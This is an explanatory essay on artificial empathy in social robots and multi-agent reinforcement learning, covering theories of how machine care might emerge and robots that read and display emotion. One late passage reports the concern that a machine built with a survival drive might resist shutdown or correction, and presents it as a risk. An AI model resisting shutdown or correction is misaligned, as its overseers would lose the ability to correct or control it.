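# Artificial empathy in social robots and multi-agent reinforcement learning

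## What artificial empathy means and what would show that care has emerged

Artificial empathy is the engineering of machines that recognise, share or respond to the states of others. The others may be people, as when a companion robot answers a user's sad face with a softer voice, or machines, as when one simulated agent gives up food so that another can keep moving. Two research communities work on it. Social robotics builds robots that interact with people through facial expression, gesture and speech. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents in a shared world, usually a small simulated one, where each learns by trial and error and affects the others through its actions. The roboticists mostly want machines that respond well to a person's feelings, while the multi-agent researchers mostly want to know when self-interested learners will cooperate. Both face the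 question of whether a machine can come to act for another's good because of how the other is faring, and if it can, whether it learned that concern or its designer built it in.

Roboticists have been asking this question for more than a decade. Lim and Yalçin (2026) explain in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* that designers of most early systems worked top-down, taking a theory of human empathy from psychology or neuroscience and writing it into the machine as rules that link the emotion it perceives to the emotion it displays. Asada (2014) objected in *Towards Artificial Empathy* that behaviour designed for one situation is hard to extend to others. He proposed that robots should acquire empathy roughly as infants do, by interacting with the people around them.

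### Knowing, feeling and caring

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, and researchers have since used it for several different capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes these capacities. The differences matter for machines because a system can have one capacity without the others.

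Cognitive empathy is knowing or inferring another's state. A torturer may have as much of it as a nurse. Both can tell from a man's face and breathing how much pain he is in, but the torturer uses this to decide where to press next, while the nurse uses it to decide how much morphine to give.

Affective empathy is having one's own internal state changed by another's state. The nurse may wince when the patient does. The most basic related process is emotional contagion, the automatic matching of another's emotion without telling self from other. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying probably shows contagion, since it cannot yet properly separate the other's distress from its own. Asada's example is a mouse that watches another mouse receive an electric shock together with a tone. The watcher later freezes when it hears the tone, though it has never felt the shock.

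Care, or concern, is a disposition to benefit another because of how the other fares, at some sacrifice to oneself and without expecting anything in return. Psychologists usually call the matching emotion sympathy or empathic concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the link between shared feeling and care as contingent. A detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough for sympathy, so a nurse who no longer shares her patients' distress can still care about them. Shared distress can also turn into personal distress, where the observer feels bad and may prefer to leave. A robot whose internal "distress" variable rises when a user cries has a form of affective empathy, but it could lower that variable just as well by turning its camera to the wall as by comforting the user.

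Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may call a mother bear altruistic in a broad sense when she risks her life for her cubs, without implying that she does it for their sake. Most of what experimenters can measure directly in machines is prosocial behaviour, and they have to infer care from it.

Better understanding of others does not guarantee kindness either. Asada places envy and schadenfreude (pleasure in another's misfortune) at the far end of the developmental path that leads through sympathy and compassion. All four require a clear distinction between self and other, which a torturer has also developed.

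The definitions above leave open whether a machine could feel any of this. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which restores something like bodily balance, yet hardly anyone supposes that it feels bad about the battery. An "internal state" can be a number in memory that changes with another's condition and steers behaviour, whether or not the machine feels anything.

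### Reward, policy and the social dilemma

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward from a program the designer wrote. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy over many trials to increase total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones. The method does not require the agent to enjoy anything. An agent that earns 1 for each apple will learn to collect apples, and training will favour pushing a rival aside if that brings in more of them.

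When several agents learn at once, the next state of the world and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. In a social dilemma, their interests partly conflict. Each agent can gain by acting selfishly, or risks losing by being the only one that doesn't, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The classic example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one common version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

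Theorists label these payoffs R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator (4) and S for the sucker's outcome (0). A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. Both hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) follows custom in calling T > R greed, because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and P > S fear, because mutual defection yields more than being exploited.

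Real cooperation takes more than one move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, which agents have to learn to carry out step by step, often with only a partial view of what the others are doing. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game with many steps in which cooperative and defecting policies, played against one another, produce four average long-run payoffs that satisfy the inequalities above. The two sets of policies can be chosen by, for instance, how often each policy attacks. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, has conditions for larger groups, including that agents do better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, and that a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.

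Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, shows how simple such a world can be. Two players collect apples, which each give a reward of 1 and grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples.

### When help is worth its cost

Suppose that an agent can help another at a cost c to itself, and that the help is worth b to the other. Suppose also that the agent's objective is its own outcome plus w times the other's outcome, where w is the weight it gives to the other. Helping changes the first part by −c and the second by +w·b. The agent therefore gains by its own lights, and will help, exactly when

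w·b > c.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, b = 3 and c = 1, because cooperating instead of defecting gives the partner 3 more points and the agent 1 fewer, whatever the partner does. Cooperation therefore becomes the better choice once w exceeds one third. The table shows the calculation for a purely selfish agent and for one that values the partner's points half as much as its own.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points | Agent's score, w = 0 | Agent's score, w = 0.5 |
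|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Against either kind of partner, defection scores higher when w = 0 and cooperation scores higher when w = 0.5. Defection would still score higher at w = 0.2, since 0.2 × 3 is only 0.6.

With w = 0 the condition reduces to 0 > c, so a selfish agent helps only when helping has a negative net cost, after counting any return the agent can expect. Suppose helping costs 1 and there is an even chance that the partner will later return the favour with one worth 3. The expected return is 1.5, so the selfish agent helps. This is reciprocity, and a single observed act of it looks the same as care. Where no such return exists, the selfish agent does not help. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social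 dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how deep-learning agents that optimise their individual rewards in sequential dilemmas usually settle into selfish behaviour that harms them all.

In the formula, cognitive empathy supplies the estimate of b, and care is a positive w. The torturer estimates b as well as the nurse does, but his w is zero or negative.

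The weight w can describe either the objective that the designer wrote or the behaviour that an observer sees. In the second case, it is the weight that would best explain what the agent gives up for others. The two weights can differ, since an agent with no term for others in its objective might still behave, after training, as though it gave them some weight. This behaviour would count as emergent care if the help brought the agent no hidden return.

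### Where concern can enter an agent

The most direct way to build in concern for others is through the reward. A designer can add a social preference, a term that depends on how other agents are doing, which writes w into the objective by hand. A related design rewards an agent for raising a partner's empowerment, meaning how much the partner's actions can influence the partner's own future. In both cases the agent may learn surprising ways of helping, but it does not have to learn to value helping because the designer has already built that in.

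Designers can also build in concern by linking agents' internal states. A homeostatic agent earns reward for keeping variables such as energy near a set point. Homeostatic coupling adds a partner's deviation from its set point to the agent's own, so the partner's hunger affects the agent much as its own hunger does. This built-in concern is easy to miss because the reward rule may refer only to the agent's own deviation, which already includes the partner's.

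Less obviously, concern could arise if an agent that has learned to anticipate its own states reuses the same network to anticipate a partner's. Some of the value it attaches to its own recovery might then carry over to the partner's. Asada describes a similar process in infants, who at first take a caregiver's actions as their own and only gradually recognise them as someone else's. An agent's resulting concern counts as emergent if the overlap arises in training without the designer imposing it, but it is at least partly built in if the designer forces one network to serve both purposes or penalises differences between the agent's representations of self and other.

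A difficulty with this route is that an agent might feed its partner simply because it cannot tell whose hunger it is registering, which would be contagion. Psychologists have argued over the human version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports the suggestion that people who feel empathy merge self and other, and the psychologist Daniel Batson's reply that if that distinction vanishes, so does the distinction between altruism and egoism. The entry finds little evidence that ordinary people literally take themselves to be someone else, but we cannot assume the same of a small neural network. To check, researchers can give the agent the information it needs to tell its own hunger from its partner's and see whether it continues to feed its partner.

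The remaining place where care could emerge is selection over generations, in which researchers repeatedly copy the agents that do well, with small random changes. If an agent's score counts only its own survival or offspring, any helpful disposition that spreads is emergent in the sense used here. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. This requires no mind, so biological altruism in a simulation doesn't prove that the agents care. Care can also exist without biological altruism. Natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their offspring's welfare, a desire for its own sake, even though acting on it increases the parents' own fitness.

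How much that history should count is disputed. The same encyclopedia entry sets out a framework by the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, who reserve "classical" altruism for desires that did not come from an evolutionarily selfish mechanism, and they count learning from reward as such a mechanism. If an organism acquired a desire for another's good because that desire was rewarded, they still call it altruistic, but only "non-classically". By the stricter standard, concern that an agent learned from its own reward could never fully qualify. The looser standard suits machines better because it depends on what a disposition is directed at and lets us ask separately how the disposition arose.

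The distinction between built-in and emergent behavior is unclear because the designer also chooses the environment. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired much more often when apples were scarce and removals long than when apples were plentiful and removals short. Agents that gave more weight to the future also attacked more readily, probably because removing a rival brings more apples only later. Larger networks attacked more too, since aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves get more reward by catching prey together, larger networks cooperated more because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone.

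No reward in these experiments referred to the other player's welfare, so any peace that appeared was emergent by definition. But the experimenters could increase or decrease it by adjusting the environment. Nor was it care, because when apples return faster than one agent can collect them, shooting a rival gains nothing, and even an agent with w = 0 leaves the rival alone. A claim of emergent concern therefore requires checking that the objective contains no term for others and that the concern persists across a reasonable range of environments. A disposition that appears in only one carefully tuned environment is close to being built in, even if the reward function has no term for others.

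### Telling care from self-interest

Motives can't be observed directly, in people or in machines. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) proposed a way to infer them in people that also works well for machines. They define altruism by its ultimate goal, the thing sought for its own sake. One act can serve several goals, but a change in circumstances that separates those goals can reveal which one the person was pursuing. In their example, Suzie is unusually attentive at the office to Frank, who has money, on a morning when she may be hoping for a concert ticket. Frank cannot tell whether she wants him or the concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John, which shows that she wanted the concert.

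Apart from care, people may help mainly to gain approval, to be repaid or to relieve their own distress, and experimenters have tried to remove these motives one at a time. In one study by Batson's group, students read notes from a lonely newcomer, "Janet", and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they declined. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not their choice was secret. In another study, students watched "Elaine" apparently receive electric shocks and could take her place. Most of those who felt strong empathy volunteered even when they were free to leave, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop feeling upset. But when a later experiment made the shocks "clearly painful", even highly empathic students showed a self-interested pattern.

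Care with a finite w predicts that last result, since a large enough c will exceed w·b for anyone. This suggests that researchers could estimate the weight a machine's behaviour gives to the other by raising c until the machine stops helping, then dividing c at that point by b. Batson and Shaw would object to making sacrifice part of the definition of care, because a comforting hug can be altruistic without any sacrifice, and because the rewards of heroism may grow with the sacrifice. They are right about motives. Sacrifice is still useful as evidence, since help that requires none fits almost any explanation, but the test must also remove any returns to the helper.

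So the most informative case is help that requires a sacrifice, goes unobserved and is given to a partner who cannot reciprocate. In a simulation, that partner must leave the game or have no action that affects the helper later. "Unobserved" must mean both that no other agent can see the act and treat the helper better or worse because of it, and that the training signal does not reward the act. Critics of the human experiments note that keeping a choice secret from the experimenter does not hide it from an all-knowing God in whom the subject believes. For a learning agent, the reward function is a real counterpart of that observer, because it registers everything it is programmed to register.

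An agent may also help out of habit. If its partners in training returned its help, it may go on helping one who cannot, because helping used to be rewarded. Batson and Shaw's account of goals suggests how to distinguish habit from care. A goal-directed agent looks for another route when the usual one is blocked, and it stops once the goal is reached. An agent that cares should therefore find a new way to get food to its partner when the experimenter closes the old one, and should stop when the partner has eaten, even if a third party provided the food. An agent acting from a habit tied to particular cues is unlikely to do either in an unfamiliar situation.

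If the agent keeps learning during the test, researchers can instead check whether helping is still rewarded. When the agent's objective is selfish and it gets nothing in return, helping lowers its reward, and further training will tend to remove the behavior, whether it came from habit or from emergent care. Helping that persists despite further training suggests that the objective includes a term for others, or that the experimenter overlooked some benefit to the agent. An agent with a large built-in w passes all of these tests easily, so passing them doesn't show where the concern came from. Researchers have to find that out by reading the objective and the wiring, and by using ablation, which means removing one component at a time, to see what the helping depends on.

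Researchers can check whether past rewards explain helping more easily in an artificial agent than in a child. Eighteen-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, without prompting or reward, even if they must leave a new toy to do it. The experimenters, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, could not rule out that someone had rewarded the children for helping earlier. With an artificial agent, researchers can record every reward it receives and retrain it from scratch in a world where helping is never rewarded.

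## Theories of how a machine could come to care

Proposals for how a machine might come to care about others differ mainly in how much they leave to learning. Asada would give a robot a body and a human caregiver and let most of its empathy develop from there. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would make the robot vulnerable, so that harm would matter to it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research at the Astera Institute, doubts that learning will produce concern for others unless part of the reward already supports it.

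### Growing up with a caregiver

*Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (Asada, Nagai and Ishihara, 2012) begins with doctors, who can infer a stranger's distress and operate calmly but often struggle to operate on their own children. Asada and his colleagues thought computers were well suited to the detached kind of understanding, since a machine can search many similar cases and apply rules, but they wanted a robot that shares the other's state directly. They proposed specifying as little as possible by hand and letting the robot learn the rest from its surroundings and the people in them.

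Asada later expanded this recipe into a sequence of stages, all involving synchronisation, under the name affective developmental robotics. A young infant banging a toy first synchronises with the toy. A caregiver then joins in, helping a lot at first and then gradually less. Once the two take turns, as in throwing and catching a ball, the infant has to hold back while the caregiver acts. Later it learns to stop synchronising with one person and start synchronising with another.

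Feelings develop in the same way. In emotional contagion, the infant's state simply matches the other's. Once the child can tell self from other, this becomes emotional empathy, because the child now represents the shared feeling as someone else's. Cognitive empathy also requires taking the other's perspective. Sympathy and compassion require self-control as well, since to comfort a crying friend, a child has to recognise the distress without crying too.

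The same ability makes envy and schadenfreude possible, because someone who can feel differently from another person can also feel the opposite. A robot that completed Asada's pathway would therefore have the capacity for schadenfreude as well as pity. Asada connects this to group membership. Members of a group stay synchronized with one another, and if two groups compete, hostility to the rival group may emerge.

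Asada expects the body to supply the first link between self and other. Seeing a movement partly activates the machinery for making it, so a robot that mimics a grimace may come to share some of the state behind it. A robot can also learn which face goes with which internal state from a caregiver's feedback, such as the way caregivers exaggerate an infant's expressions back at it. Asada describes a model by Yukie Nagai and colleagues in which a robot starts with blurred vision and cannot tell its own actions from a person's, so it links both to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpens, it learns to tell them apart but keeps the old link, which lets it imitate what it sees. Asada acknowledges that this is a model of imitation, but he thinks imitation is closely connected to empathy.

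Asada assumes that, before any of this learning begins, infants have a basic sense of pleasure and displeasure and varying levels of arousal. He also assumes that motor resonance, the matching of seen to performed movement, is largely hardwired or at least works very early. The robot also needs a person who already cares enough to play with it. None of these builds in a concern for others' welfare, so any such concern would be largely emergent, although in Nagai's model the designers chose the blurred vision that makes self and other overlap.

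The weakest step is from sharing or understanding another's state to wanting to change it. Asada's account explains how a robot might learn to estimate b, the benefit of its help, and how it might keep another's distress from overwhelming it. It doesn't explain why w, the weight on the other's outcome, should be positive. Group membership may explain when w changes sign, but not why a friend's suffering should matter at all. A different theory is that a robot might help because a person's half-finished action doesn't match its predictions.

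Asada conceded some of this. He wrote that no computational model of the whole process yet existed, that researchers had not intensively studied how empathy relates to intrinsic motivation, and that the models he reviewed left out emotional states arising from the internal organs. The 2012 paper had also left pain to future work, including how a robot could understand what pain means and not just register it as a signal.

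### Giving the machine something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes using soft robotics to build machines that regulate themselves much as organisms do and might therefore care about what they do. Researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are. An organism's overriding goal is to stay alive. It pursues this goal through homeostasis, the regulation of its body within limits compatible with life, and its feelings are the mental expression of how well that regulation is going. In a passage quoted in the Science News article *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they wrote that today's robots lack feelings and that engineers do not design them to represent their internal states in a form they could experience.

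The care described so far is only for the machine itself, and self-maintenance alone can lead a machine to do very little. Shigeki Sugano's group at Waseda University built an early robot, WAMOEBA, whose emotional expressions depended on self-preservation. Asada points out that the best thing for such a system to do is sleep unless something disturbs it, because sleeping saves energy.

Man and Damasio then joined a larger group that extended the argument to caring about other people. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on its cognitive and performative sides and overlooked affect, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They compared such AI to people who learn to read others' emotions and respond appropriately while feeling little of their pain. They proposed AI that is both "artificially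 vulnerable" and "fully empathic". Damasio says in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

Step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The machine has internal variables, such as energy or temperature, that must stay within limits, and events can push them out.
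2. It acts to bring them back, so damage to itself matters to it.
3. It can tell when someone else is suffering damage.
4. The other's damage also pushes the machine's own variables out of range.
5. It therefore acts to prevent or repair the other's damage.

The 2019 proposal supplies the first two steps, and cognitive empathy supplies the third. The fourth doesn't follow from vulnerability and has to be assumed separately. A machine that has run out of power many times may still not care when another machine runs out. In the condition w·b > c, vulnerability makes c something real to lose, and it may improve the estimate of b because the machine can draw on its own experience, but it doesn't change w. A vulnerable machine may even have more reason to refuse to help, since helping can use up something it needs to survive.

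Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas AI fears nothing. But sociopaths also show that a creature can be mortal and afraid and still care little about what happens to others.

"Fully empathic" presumably covers the fourth step, in which case the 2023 claim is that vulnerability is necessary for care, not that it is sufficient. This is more plausible but still open to doubt, because a designer can write a positive w into the reward of a program that nothing can damage, and the program will give up points for its partner. Defenders of the vulnerability argument could answer that such a program is only following a number, and that it would stop being helpful in situations the designer didn't foresee. Researchers can test this claim about the program's behaviour.

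Crable describes how a developer could use vulnerability to shape an AI's behaviour. The developer could give the AI variables that stand for its "integrity" or "health" and arrange for undesired actions to upset them and good actions to stabilise them. The designer would still decide which actions are good, and the artificial body would only convey that decision to the machine.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, tried to derive the missing premise. Their agent is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its way of choosing actions. It is also mortal, meaning that it can enter states it cannot leave. Such a state has zero empowerment because every action leads to the same place, whereas an agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has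 log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent that must survive for a long time therefore does well to keep many future states within reach, and other agents can increase or reduce the number it can reach.

From here, the group sees two ways an agent could come to care for others. The first is that a partner's survival may widen the agent's own options, which makes protecting the partner "instrumentally valuable". This is reasonable, but it gives the agent no reason to look after someone who will never be useful again. Longer horizons do not always favour the partner either. In the Gathering game described earlier, agents that gave more weight to the future fired at their rivals more readily. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict others for short-term gain, but they think this is often a poor strategy in open-ended worlds where some losses are irreversible. That seems to depend on the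 world, particularly on whether the other agent is mainly a helper or a competitor for the same food.

The second way is more ambitious. The group argues that if the agent is part of the world, the boundary between self and environment isn't fixed, and the agent's model of itself can grow to include whatever it reliably predicts and coordinates with. Its drive to preserve itself would then cover a reliable partner too. The group suggests that something similar explains why social animals identify so quickly with others that mimic them or move in time with them. Asada's pathway also starts with this kind of mimicry and synchrony.

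But reliability is an odd basis for care. The paper mentions eldercare as one use for such machines, and the people there who need the most care are often the hardest to predict or coordinate with. An agent that cared in proportion to how well it could coordinate with something might care more for a wheelchair than for the confused patient sitting in it, because the wheelchair is usually more predictable.

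Solitary animals raise another difficulty, because they are as vulnerable and mortal as social ones. The group replies that a solitary life may be a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better. If so, vulnerability and mortality do not lead to care unless something else moves the agent away from that optimum.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite as support simulations in which agents helped a partner only when the partner's state fed directly into their own drive, and not when they could merely observe it. Yoshida and Man (2024) reported this result in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and it recurs in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Christov-Moore and colleagues write that extending the self to include others appears to help care emerge. However, the experimenters built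 in the coupling, so the simulations assume the fourth premise and don't show how an agent would acquire the coupling.

Acting on the theory also carries a risk. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, though they suspect that powerful machines with no stake in the world would be more dangerous. If care doesn't require a survival drive, designers don't need to take that risk to build a machine that cares.

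### Why learning may not be enough

Both Asada's pathway and the idea of an expanding self rely on overlap between self and other. The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a general version of this idea in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), and Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default*. Millidge notes that a brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to predict rewards from a compressed description of what is happening. If the descriptions of "I am eating" and "you are eating" are similar, the brain will assign some of the value it learned from the first to the second. An agent with an entirely selfish reward could then be pleased by someone else's meal.

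Byrnes objects that this spillover wouldn't last. Tofu and feta look alike and are both eaten with a fork, but adults who love one may dislike the other, because tasting feta corrects any expectation they carried over from tofu. Similarly, watching a friend eat tofu produces neither taste nor fullness, so the brain learns that the friend's meals are not rewarding.

Suppose an agent predicts reward from two inputs, "someone is eating" with weight u and "it is me" with weight v. Its own meals switch on both inputs and bring a reward of 1. A simple learner that starts with both weights at zero and is trained only on its own meals will divide the credit equally, so that u = v = 0.5. It will then predict a reward of 0.5 when a friend eats, but the actual reward is 0. The only weights that fit both kinds of meal are u = 0 and v = 1. After enough experience, the agent still detects that its friend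 is eating but no longer assigns any value to it.

The argument depends on continued learning. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says he has brains in mind, which update their desires continuously. Engineers often train a network and then fix its weights, and if they do so early enough, the network could keep some spillover indefinitely.

The argument also depends on the friend's meals having no consequences for the agent. One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that young social animals may depend on others so heavily that others' well-being predicts their own. Byrnes answered that people drop lessons from childhood once their situation changes. He was forbidden to drive as a child, but started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. By the same reasoning, a child's self-interested concern for its parents should disappear once the child becomes financially independent.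 Byrnes accepts that an evolved mechanism might stop the brain from correcting the spillover, but he wants defenders of this idea to say what the mechanism is.

Other commenters objected that people predict one another by using their own minds to simulate the other person, which makes them share some of that person's feelings. Byrnes agrees that such simulation happens by default but denies that a prosocial motive comes with it. One of the commenters described turning a losing game around at the last minute and chuckling while vividly imagining the opponent's dismay.

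Byrnes therefore looks for the source of concern in the reward itself. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge. The Steering Subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genetically specified circuits generate rewards. The difficulty is that the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to mean "my friend is sad".

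He suggests that innate detectors for cues such as faces and voices switch on a signal that one is thinking of another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Predictors that learned from one's own feelings keep running, but now use what one knows about the other person, so they estimate how that person feels. Another circuit turns the estimate into reward. A friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while the reverse is true for an enemy. The effect is larger in encounters that feel important.

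In the earlier notation, the predictors estimate b, and the circuit sets w by multiplying a friend-or-enemy value by a measure of importance. The same circuit produces both compassion and spite because the friend-or-enemy value gives w a sign, which Asada's pathway lacks.

This part of the theory is much less certain than the objection to Millidge, which would stand even if Byrnes's circuit turned out to be wrong. Byrnes says he is confident about the division of the brain but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them, but says this behaviour doesn't require his circuit, since hearing another rat's happy squeak might be rewarding by itself.

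On Byrnes's own account, human social instincts evolved without anyone designing them. His objection therefore shows at most that learning within one lifetime is not enough. It does not rule out selection over many generations producing a similar circuit in machines.

A third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) keeps the claim that compassion and spite depend on innate drives. Byrnes made a larger revision in *Social drives 1*, dividing the circuit's output into four reward streams, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself. "Sympathy Reward" makes people want their friends to be happy. But it also makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or really doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever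 keep looking. Part of his explanation is "Approval Reward", the pleasure of imagining that others admire one's compassion. If he is right, a machine with only sympathy in its reward might learn to avoid people who are suffering.

### Predictions that divide the theories

The theories differ most clearly over what should happen as a learner gets better at telling itself from others. In Asada's theory, sympathy requires this distinction, so a robot should respond more helpfully to a distressed partner as the distinction sharpens. Byrnes's argument suggests that if an agent with a selfish reward helps without return, it should do so most often early in training, when it still partly confuses the partner's state with its own, and less often as training continues. Researchers could test this by measuring, at regular intervals as the same agent trains, how well it tells itself from others and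 how much it helps.

A second experiment would train two agents to depend on each other, then remove one agent's ability to contribute. If the other agent had helped only to protect its own options, it should stop helping as it continues to learn. If its self had expanded to include its partner, it should keep helping as long as the partner stayed predictable, but help less if the experimenters made the partner erratic, even if the partner needed more help. Byrnes would expect the help to stop in either case unless the partner's welfare affected the helper's reward.

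To test whether vulnerability matters, researchers would have to vary separately whether events can damage the agent and whether the partner's condition counts toward its reward. Byrnes's theory attributes caring to the second factor. The 2023 argument implies that invulnerable agents with a social reward would help less reliably, especially in unfamiliar situations. Yoshida and Man modeled every agent as vulnerable and varied only its access to the partner's state. Their results therefore count against vulnerability being sufficient, at least in very simple worlds, but leave open whether it is necessary.

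Experimenters could also let an agent give up a small amount of reward to stop perceiving its partner. Byrnes's account of sympathy predicts that the agent will often do so when helping would mean giving up more. With a direct coupling that works whether or not the agent perceives its partner, the agent should help, because blocking its perception would not remove the coupling. A programmer can build such a coupling between two simulated agents by copying a number from one to the other. But a robot looking after a person can detect the person's distress only through its cameras and microphones, so it could avoid perceiving the distress by pointing them elsewhere.

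## Robots that read and display emotion, and how people judge them

The theories above mostly concern machines that researchers have not yet built. The empathic robots that people have met are simpler. They estimate how a person feels from their face or voice, then respond with an expression, gesture or sentence that fits the estimate. Their makers usually evaluate them by asking people what they thought of the robot.

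### From a face to a response

Since the early 1990s, engineers have built robots and animated on-screen characters that read and display emotion. Lim and Yalçin describe a typical design with three parts. A perception module takes in video, sound or touch and detects an emotion or its cause. A behaviour controller selects a response, and an expression module expresses it through the face, voice or body. Kismet, the classic early robot, had no language but responded to people with a suitable posture, tone of voice and facial expression.

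Systems differ most in the controller. *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction* (Park and Whang, 2022) distinguishes between the process that runs inside the robot, the internal outcome it produces, and the response that people see, because a robot might register someone's sadness and not show it. The process can be as simple as copying a cheerful face and changing the robot's own state to match. It can also involve perspective taking, as when a robot sees a tired student in exam week and infers that she has probably slept too little. The outcome may match the person's emotion or differ from it, as when a child's fear leads to concern in the robot.

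The iCat, a cat-like robot made by Philips, shows how the parts fit together. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction*, programmed it to play chess with children on an electronic board. Suppose a child has just lost her queen and is frowning:

1. The robot combines what its camera picks up with the state of the game and calculates how likely it is that her feelings are positive or negative.
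2. It appraises the position from her side of the board and selects one of nine emotional expressions. A slower-changing mood also affects its face.
3. If her estimated feeling is negative, it chooses a supportive behaviour from a list. It may offer a hint, tell her that she had no better options, or deliberately play a bad move.
4. It displays the expression and speaks the sentence. It also stores who won, so that it can mention the game when she comes back the next week.

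The designers wrote most of this by hand, taking the kinds of support from a psychological theory. Only the choice among supportive behaviours adapts to the individual child. Rules like these are easy to inspect, but they can produce unsuitable behaviour in settings the theory didn't cover. Lim and Yalçin mention MAX, a game-playing virtual character that cheered when its human opponent won. Users found this strange in a competitive game, but a version with no emotions irritated them even more.

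A neural network can instead learn to map input directly to a response, without a separate controller. Large language models learn sympathetic phrasing from enormous amounts of human text. Lim and Yalçin think these models respond well to context but lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older systems. In robots, they also have to respond in real time, since a delay of a few seconds can spoil a well-chosen sentence.

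Newer robots often combine both approaches. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, described the user's emotion in words and generated an apology to suit it. The experimenters checked the description against the user's own report by turning both into lists of numbers and calculating the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means the two are close in meaning. This checks cognitive empathy, but only against what the user was willing to report.

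People can also misread the emotion a robot displays. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) showed 100 people online ten short clips of Reachy Mini, a small robot with few moving parts and no human face. Viewers often named the wrong emotion. They recognised anger, sadness and interest more reliably than love, pleasure, shame or disgust, and were generally better at telling whether an expression was pleasant or unpleasant, calm or excited, than at naming the specific emotion. They also judged the robot warmer and more sociable when its expression was positive, so a robot in the studies below may score well on warmth just by looking happy.

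### A robot that learns from being mirrored

Asada's group tried to have a robot learn the link between a person's facial expression and a feeling, which designers usually write by hand. They modelled the step in Asada's developmental pathway that psychologists call intuitive parenting, in which a caregiver mirrors the baby's expressions. The baby can't see its own face, but it can see the caregiver's while it has the feeling, so it can learn to associate that expression with the feeling.

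In *Categorization of internal state and facial expression by observing others*, Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2006) gave a robot an internal state, stored as numbers in memory, to stand in for feelings. They based it on James Russell's psychological space, whose two main dimensions are pleasantness and arousal. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal, while boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal. The same researchers described the robot and its training more fully in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* (2007).

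During training, something outside the robot changes its internal state, and the robot's face changes accordingly. A caregiver sees this and mimics or exaggerates the expression. The robot's camera then picks up the caregiver's face while the state that started the exchange is still active, and a Hebbian learning rule strengthens the connection between the two. In its simplest form, the rule is

Δm = η · x · y,

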